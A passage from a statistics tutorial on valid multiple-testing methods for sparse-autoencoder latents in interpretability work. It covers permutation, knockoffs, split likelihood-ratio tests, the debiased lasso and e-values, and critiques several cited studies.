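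Splitting the data also raises κ in joint tests. Reserving half of the 4,096 sentences for selection leaves 2,048 for a regression on 512 latents. This raises κ from 1/8 to 1/4, and the rescaling factor under the global null from 1.147 to about 1.4. To keep κ at 1/8, the researcher would have to select 256 latents instead of 512.

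## Which tests stay valid without the chi-square approximation?

An analyst can get a p-value without Wilks' theorem by shuffling the labels or by drawing new values for a latent, since either method gives a null distribution directly. Some other tests rely on an inequality that holds at every sample size. The choice between them depends mostly on whether the question is marginal or joint.

### Shuffling the labels

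Shuffling the 4,096 sentiment labels among the sentences preserves the latents' values and their correlations with one another, but makes any relation to the label accidental. If a latent is unrelated to the label, its shuffled data are as likely as the original data, so computing its test statistic on many shuffles estimates the statistic's distribution under the null hypothesis.

Peter Westfall and Stanley Young extended this idea to many tests at once:

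1. Run a marginal test on every latent and record the p-values $P_j$.
2. Shuffle the labels, repeat all the tests and record only the smallest p-value. Do this *N* times.
3. Give latent *j* the adjusted p-value $(1+b_j)/(N+1)$, where $b_j$ is the number of shuffles whose smallest p-value was at or below $P_j$.

Rejecting when the adjusted p-value is at most 5% controls the family-wise error rate. Recording the largest test statistic instead of the smallest p-value works the same way. The p-values in step 1 don't need to be accurate, because the shuffles calibrate them, but they should be comparable across latents. Likelihood-ratio p-values are too small for some latents that fire on about 17 sentences, and these latents would make the cutoff stricter for all the others. Computing the step 1 p-values with Fisher's exact test avoids this problem.

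The 1 in the numerator counts the original labels as one of the possible arrangements. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that without it, a researcher who tests 30,000 unrelated genes separately with 1,000 shuffles would get a p-value of exactly zero for about 30 of them. Those results stay significant after any correction for multiple testing. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) also finds that including the original arrangement can make the test exact.

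Using the smallest p-value also saves computation. A Bonferroni correction on separate permutation p-values for 32,768 latents would need at least 655,359 shuffles, but 999 are enough with the smallest p-value, for any number of latents. With a simple statistic such as the difference in class means, 999 shuffles take seconds on an ordinary computer.

The shuffles also account for correlation between latents. If the 32,768 latents came in 4,096 independent groups of eight exact copies, Bonferroni's cutoff would still be 1.5 in a million, while the shuffles would raise it to about 12.5 in a million. In *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011) prove that almost no procedure with a single cutoff can improve on shuffling when the tests fall into many independent blocks and few effects are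 real. The result holds even if the number of examples stays fixed while the number of tests grows.

The guarantee is simplest when no latent is related to the label. When some are, it requires that shuffling the labels leave the joint distribution of the null latents' p-values unchanged. This condition holds in the examples of Meinshausen and colleagues, where the label can shift a latent's average but changes nothing else. It can fail if two latents are each unrelated to the label but informative about it as a pair. Applying Bonferroni to separate permutation p-values doesn't require this condition.

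Interpretability researchers already use the method. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) looked for places inside the language model Mistral-7B where the distances between demographic groups match the distances between their real survey answers. Robbani searched 1,089 locations, including 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. When Robbani shuffled the groups, the 95th percentile of the best head's correlation was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group. A correlation of 0.4 would therefore be weak evidence without a correction for the number of locations searched. With the groups unshuffled, the highest correlations were between 0.45 and 0.74, and they were significant for all six types.

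### Keeping prompts together

The shuffled data are as likely as the original only if the rows are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Tokens from the same prompt break this condition. In *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) handle such data by permuting whole blocks. If each of 64 prompts has one label, the analyst shuffles the 64 labels and gives every token its prompt's new label. With 32 positive prompts there are about $1.8\times10^{18}$ arrangements. With only eight prompts, four of them positive, there are 70, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.029.

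When labels vary within a prompt, the analyst can instead shuffle them inside each prompt. *Multi-level block permutation* calls this scheme within-block exchangeability. It is risky for token labels because neighbouring tokens resemble each other more than distant ones.

A permutation test by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, shows why the unit of shuffling matters. They compared about 32,000 latents between a language model's answers to introspective questions and its answers to practical ones, such as recipe requests. The largest difference in mean activation was 31.55. Across 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 3.34, and never reached the observed value. But the roughly 4,000 answers came from only 40 prompts, with 100 answers each, and they shuffled answers instead of prompts. If all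 the answers to a prompt had the same activations, shuffling prompts would produce differences about ten times larger, and the interval would extend to about 33, above the observed difference. Real answers vary more than that, so the finding probably holds, but its p-value of 0.005 is too optimistic.

The analyst also has to repeat every step that uses the labels in each permutation. For example, *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which decodes judgements about evidence from a model's internal states, uses 1,000 permutations. Each one draws one random relabelling for each scenario and applies it to all of that scenario's examples. Where the researchers had used the data to choose the strength of the probe's penalty, they chose it again in every permutation.

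### Why shuffling can't test a joint hypothesis

Shuffling the labels removes their relation to every latent, but a joint null hypothesis is only that one latent adds nothing to the others. If the analyst shuffles the labels and refits the full regression each time, the statistics follow the global null distribution, a(κ) times a chi-square. With 512 latents and 4,096 sentences, a(κ) is 1.147. At γ² = 5 the correct factor is about 1.22, so a 5% test based on the shuffles would reject about 5.7% of true null hypotheses.

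In linear regression, the Freedman–Lane procedure regresses the outcome on the features not being tested, shuffles the residuals, adds the fitted values back and refits the full model. Winkler and colleagues found that it controlled false positives well in simulations, but it is only approximate, because residuals depend on one another even when the underlying errors don't. *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (2026) studies a related test that limits the false positive rate to twice the nominal level in finite samples, and shows that this factor of two can't be lowered without further assumptions. Both methods require exchangeable errors, which 0-or-1 labels don't have because their error variance changes with the predicted probability.

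### Drawing new values for a latent

In *Panning for Gold*, Candès and colleagues leave the labels alone and simulate the latent. Their conditional randomisation test has three steps:

1. Model the distribution of latent *j* given all the other latents.
2. Draw a new value of latent *j* for every sentence from this model, without using the labels, and recompute the test statistic. Do this *N* times.
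3. Report $(1+b)/(N+1)$, where *b* is the number of draws whose statistic was at least as large as the real one.

The null hypothesis is that the label is independent of latent *j* once the other latents are known. If this is true and the model in step 1 is correct, the real column is one more draw from that model, so the p-value is valid at any sample size and for any p/n. The test can use any statistic, including the latent's weight in a lasso, and the label doesn't have to follow a logistic curve.

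In the earlier example of a wrong curve, the uninformative latent B got a weight of about −0.49. If we redrew B by turning it on in a new random half of the sentences where latent A is 2, its weight would again be near −0.49, so the original weight wouldn't stand out.

Step 1 is the hard part. For a sparse latent, a reasonable model first predicts whether the latent fires and then how strongly. This model doesn't use sentiment labels, so the analyst can fit it on unlimited unlabelled text. The test also takes a lot of computation, since a Bonferroni correction over 512 latents needs at least 10,239 draws per latent, or 5.2 million refits in total. The analyst can make this practical by fitting the label on the other latents once and then testing only the residuals against each draw.

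### Knockoffs

Model-X knockoffs, from the same paper, replace the repeated draws with a single artificial copy of each latent. The copies must be constructed so that swapping any set of latents with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all 2p columns unchanged. They must also be constructed without looking at the labels. The analyst fits one model to all 2p columns and computes

$$W_j=|\hat\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|,$$

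where $\tilde\beta_j$ is the weight of the copy. A latent that adds no information is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of latents with $W_j\le -t$ therefore estimates the number of false discoveries among those with $W_j\ge t$. The analyst selects every latent with $W_j$ at or above the smallest *t* for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q.$$

The knockoff+ filter controls the false discovery rate at level *q* for the same null hypothesis as the conditional randomisation test. It needs only one fit, but it gives no p-values, and its result depends on the random copies. Because it adds 1 to the numerator of its estimated false discovery proportion, at *q* = 0.1 it selects either no latents or at least ten.

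### Enkhbayar's 129 latents

In the sentiment study, Enkhbayar applied knockoffs to the 512 most active latents. An L1-penalised logistic regression on these latents and their knockoff copies, 1,024 columns in all, gave the importance scores. At a target false discovery rate of 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. Under the knockoff rule, this means at most 11 latents had scores of −0.158 or lower. If the copies were correct, this imbalance would be strong evidence that many of the 129 matter.

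But the copies aren't correct. Enkhbayar generated each one as a weighted sum of the real latents plus Gaussian noise, with weights chosen to match the latents' estimated covariances. This method is exact only for Gaussian features. Latent 26371, one of the highest-ranked, is active in only 5.2% of the sentences, but its copy is almost never exactly zero and can be negative, so swapping the two would be easy to detect.

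This difference in shape can produce false discoveries, though such differences aren't always harmful. If latent B's copy is a weighted sum of the latents plus noise, it can't help correct the logistic curve once A and B are in the model. In a large sample without a penalty, the copy's weight tends to zero while B keeps its weight of −0.49. B therefore scores higher than its copy every time, although it adds no information about the label. The paper claims to need no assumption of normality, which is true of knockoffs in general but not of these copies.

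To measure how much this matters, the analyst could keep the real table of latents, generate labels from 50 chosen latents through a curve that isn't logistic, run the whole procedure and count the false discoveries. Shuffled labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because it arises only when some latents are related to the labels. The study includes no such check and no held-out data. It reports 77.4% accuracy on the training sentences, but an unpenalised linear fit to 1,024 uninformative columns would reach about 72%.

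Enkhbayar reports that the selected latents' average score is 5.4 times the average magnitude of the rejected latents' scores. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because selecting on the score guarantees a gap. Selecting the top quarter of Gaussian noise would give a ratio of about 2. The other 75% of latents are not necessarily noise, since a latent can miss the threshold because its effect is small or because another latent carries the same information. The 129 selected latents are a reasonable shortlist, but the 10% error rate is unproven.

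### The split likelihood-ratio test

Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, keep the likelihood ratio but replace the chi-square distribution with a simple inequality. The analyst splits the sentences into two halves, $D_0$ and $D_1$, and fits the full model on $D_1$ to get the weights $\hat\beta_1$. The analyst then fits the model without latent *j* on $D_0$ to get $\hat\beta_0$, and compares the two fits on $D_0$:

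$$U=\frac{L_0(\hat\beta_1)}{L_0(\hat\beta_0)},\qquad\text{reject if }U>\frac1\alpha.$$

Here $L_0$ is the probability that the model assigns to the labels in $D_0$. The weights $\hat\beta_1$ don't depend on these labels, so the ratio of their likelihood to that of the true weights has an average of at most 1. If the null hypothesis is true, $\hat\beta_0$ fits $D_0$ at least as well as the true weights do, so *U* is at most this ratio. Since *U* is non-negative and its average is then also at most 1, it exceeds 1/α with probability at most α, by Markov's inequality.

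This guarantee holds for any n, any p and any way of choosing $\hat\beta_1$, including a ridge or lasso fit. The analyst can also average *U* over many random splits and keep the same cutoff, as *PHYSTAT Informal Review* (2024) describes. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one split but requires two fits per split. The labels must still be independent and follow the logistic model. Takatsu (2025), in *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference*, notes that the guarantee doesn't generally carry over to the best-fitting weights when the model is wrong. With enough data, the split test would reject the null hypothesis for latent B as well.

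On the scale of 2 log U, the cutoff is close to the chi-square one, particularly for small α.

| Level | Chi-square cutoff | Split-test cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, one test | 3.84 | 5.99 |
| 5%, Bonferroni for 10,000 tests | 20.8 | 24.4 |

### Why nuisance weights drain its power

The test statistics differ much more than these cutoffs do. The ordinary test compares two models fitted to the same sentences, so fitting noise with the other latents' weights raises both likelihoods equally. In the split test, the smaller model fits the noise in $D_0$, while the full model has estimation errors from $D_1$. Each additional nuisance weight, meaning one the analyst must fit but isn't testing, raises twice the smaller model's log-likelihood by about 1 and lowers twice the full model's by about 1.

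Strieder and Drton (2022), in *On the choice of the splitting ratio*, derive the large-sample distribution for a fixed number of weights. With equal halves, one tested weight and *d* weights in total, the mean is

$$\mathbb E[2\log U]\approx 1-2d+\frac{\delta}{2},$$

where δ measures the size of the effect and grows in proportion to n. For 512 weights and no effect, the mean is −1,023 and the standard deviation is about 64, so the test essentially never rejects at a cutoff of 5.99. The next table uses this formula to estimate how many times more sentences the split test needs than the chi-square test for an even chance of detecting the same effect.

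| Weights in the regression | 5% level | Bonferroni for 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (one latent and an intercept) | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 23 | 6 |
| 512 | 540 | 100 |

A better estimate of $\hat\beta_1$ removes at most the half of the penalty that comes from the full model. Changing the split doesn't help much either. Strieder and Drton gain power by evaluating on less than half the data when they test many weights at once, but *Hypothesis testing with e-values* reports that the split ratio they propose tends to one half when the number of tested weights is fixed. Timmy Tse and Anthony Davison propose lowering the cutoff, but Drton, Shi and Strieder (2023) point out in *Discussion of "A note on universal inference"* that this gives up the guarantee for irregular problems, which was the reason to use the method.

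Takatsu replaces Markov's inequality with a normal approximation, after correcting for bias and dividing by an estimated standard error. This restores the correct error rate in large samples, even when the model is wrong. But it requires accurate estimates of the nuisance quantities, and these are hard to get when p is large.

The test also can't reject if the latents other than *j* separate the classes in $D_0$, because the smaller model then assigns the observed labels a probability of essentially 1, so *U* can't exceed 1. With 512 latents and 2,048 sentences in $D_0$, this separation should happen once the latents allow an accuracy above about 85%.

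### More latents than sentences

The debiased lasso can produce joint p-values even when p exceeds n, provided that very few latents have nonzero weights. Ma, Cai and Li (2018), in *Global and Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Logistic Regression Models*, start with an L1-penalised logistic regression. They then regress each latent on all the others, again with an L1 penalty, and use the unpredicted part $\hat\eta_{ij}$ to correct the latent's weight:

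$$\check\beta_j=\hat\beta_j+\frac{\sum_i v_{ij}(y_i-\hat\pi_i)}{\sum_i v_{ij}\hat w_i x_{ij}},\qquad v_{ij}=\frac{\hat\eta_{ij}}{\hat w_i},\qquad \hat w_i=\hat\pi_i(1-\hat\pi_i).$$

If the null hypothesis is true, the corrected weight divided by its standard error is approximately standard normal. The correction resembles the one for ridge probes, but here the theory holds only if the remaining bias vanishes. Ma and colleagues prove that their procedure for testing all the weights controls the false discovery rate in the limit, with p growing as fast as a power of n. Their proof uses separate data for the initial fit and the correction, but the procedure also works well in their simulations without this split.

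The sparsity condition follows from the size of that bias. Let *k* be the number of latents with nonzero weights. The errors in the lasso weights add up to about $k\sqrt{\log p/n}$ in absolute value. The products of $\hat\eta_{ij}$ with any other latent sum to about $\sqrt{n\log p}$. The bias is therefore of order $k\log p$, compared with random noise of order $\sqrt n$, so the method needs

$$\frac{k\log p}{\sqrt n}\to0.$$

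With 4,096 sentences and 32,768 latents, $\sqrt n$ is 64 and log p is 10.4, so *k* should be well below 6. For 512 latents it should be well below 10. These limits leave out constants, but a label such as sentiment probably involves dozens of latents, more than either limit. The method is better suited to narrower labels, such as whether a sentence mentions a particular city. It is also slow, since it needs a separate penalised regression for every latent tested.

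### Selecting on one half and testing on the other

The simplest way to reduce p is to select latents on half of the sentences and test them on the other half. The analyst can use any selection method on the first half, including reading the sentences, because the second half isn't used for selection. If 20 latents are selected, the second regression has κ = 20/2,048, or about 0.01, and its chi-square p-values are accurate enough for a Bonferroni correction over 20 tests. If several hundred are selected, the analyst would need a rescaled test, such as one using SLOE.

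Each joint test accounts only for the other 19 latents, so a latent can pass because it is correlated with one that was not selected in the first half. Results also vary with the split, and the guarantee no longer holds if an analyst tries several splits and reports the best result.

Splitting the sentences into halves reduces power moderately. Suppose a latent has about a 50% chance of passing a marginal test on all 4,096 sentences, with a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 latents. It would also have about a 50% chance of reaching the top 20 in the first half. If it did, it would have about a 66% chance of passing a marginal test in the second half, with a correction for 20 latents. Splitting therefore lowers its overall chance from about 50% to about a third.

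Splitting the data also gives an estimate of effect size that is not inflated by selection. In Robbani's study, the best head for groups defined by age and political party had a correlation of 0.74 on the data used to choose it, but 0.59 to 0.63 when separate data were used for choosing and scoring. For groups defined by race and religion, the correlation fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32.

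### E-values and stopping early

An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The split likelihood ratio is one example. As with *U*, the analyst rejects the null when the e-value reaches 1/α. E-values are most useful relative to p-values when a researcher checks the results as they accumulate. Checking an ordinary 5% test ten times at equal intervals and stopping at the first significant result raises its false positive rate to about 19%.

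Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies e-values to interventions on neural networks. Each experiment gives a score $Y_t$ between 0 and 1, such as the share of a behaviour that returns when the researcher restores certain activations. To test whether the average score is some value $\mu_0$, the researcher tracks

$$K_n=\prod_{t=1}^n\left[1+\lambda_t(Y_t-\mu_0)\right],$$

where $\lambda_t$ is a bet chosen from the earlier scores only. If the average really is $\mu_0$, each factor averages 1, and the probability that $K_n$ ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The researcher can therefore stop at any time.

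Asiaee tested circuits, or small sets of attention heads, that GPT-2 Small uses to identify who receives an object in a sentence. Restoring a 13-head circuit recovered 97.2% of the behaviour on average. The betting method established a recovery of at least 90% after 102 runs, while a method that uses only the range of the scores needed 1,875. The scores were clipped to lie between 0 and 1. This is harmless for claims like this one, but it would invalidate a test of whether a component has any effect, because clipping the negative values gives even a component with no effect a positive average.

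These tests measure the effects of interventions, so they don't test whether a latent is associated with a label. They also need a correction when a researcher scans many components. For 32,768 latents, Asiaee's Bonferroni correction raises the cutoff for $K_n$ from 20 to 655,360. Since $K_n$ grows exponentially when an effect is real, reaching the higher cutoff takes roughly 4.5 times as many runs. Asiaee names false discovery rate control with e-values as the next step. Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas published such a procedure in 2022. It rejects the hypotheses with the $k$ largest of $m$ e-values if the smallest of those $k$ is at least $m/(\alpha k)$. It works under any dependence between the tests, without the extra factor that Benjamini–Hochberg needs.

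### The methods side by side

In this table, p/n refers to the regression that the method fits, and "independent" means independent sentences, or independent prompts if tokens share one.

| Method | Null hypothesis | Main assumptions | Workable p/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shuffling with the smallest p-value | The latent is unrelated to the label | Exchangeable sentences or prompts | No limit on m, since each latent has its own test |
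| Conditional randomisation | The latent adds no information to the others | Independent; correct model of the latent given the others | Any, including above 1 |
| Knockoffs | The latent adds no information to the others | Independent; correct joint model of all the latents | Any in principle; below 1 in Enkhbayar's version |
| Split likelihood-ratio test | The latent's weight is zero | Independent; correct logistic model | Valid at any value, but useful only near 0 |
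| Debiased lasso | The latent's weight is zero | Independent; correct logistic model; very few nonzero weights | Can exceed 1 |
| Selection on one half, chi-square test on the other | The latent's weight is zero among those selected | Independent; correct logistic model | Up to a few percent in the second half |
| Betting e-values | The average effect of an intervention equals a stated value | Independent; bounded scores | Not applicable, since there is no regression |
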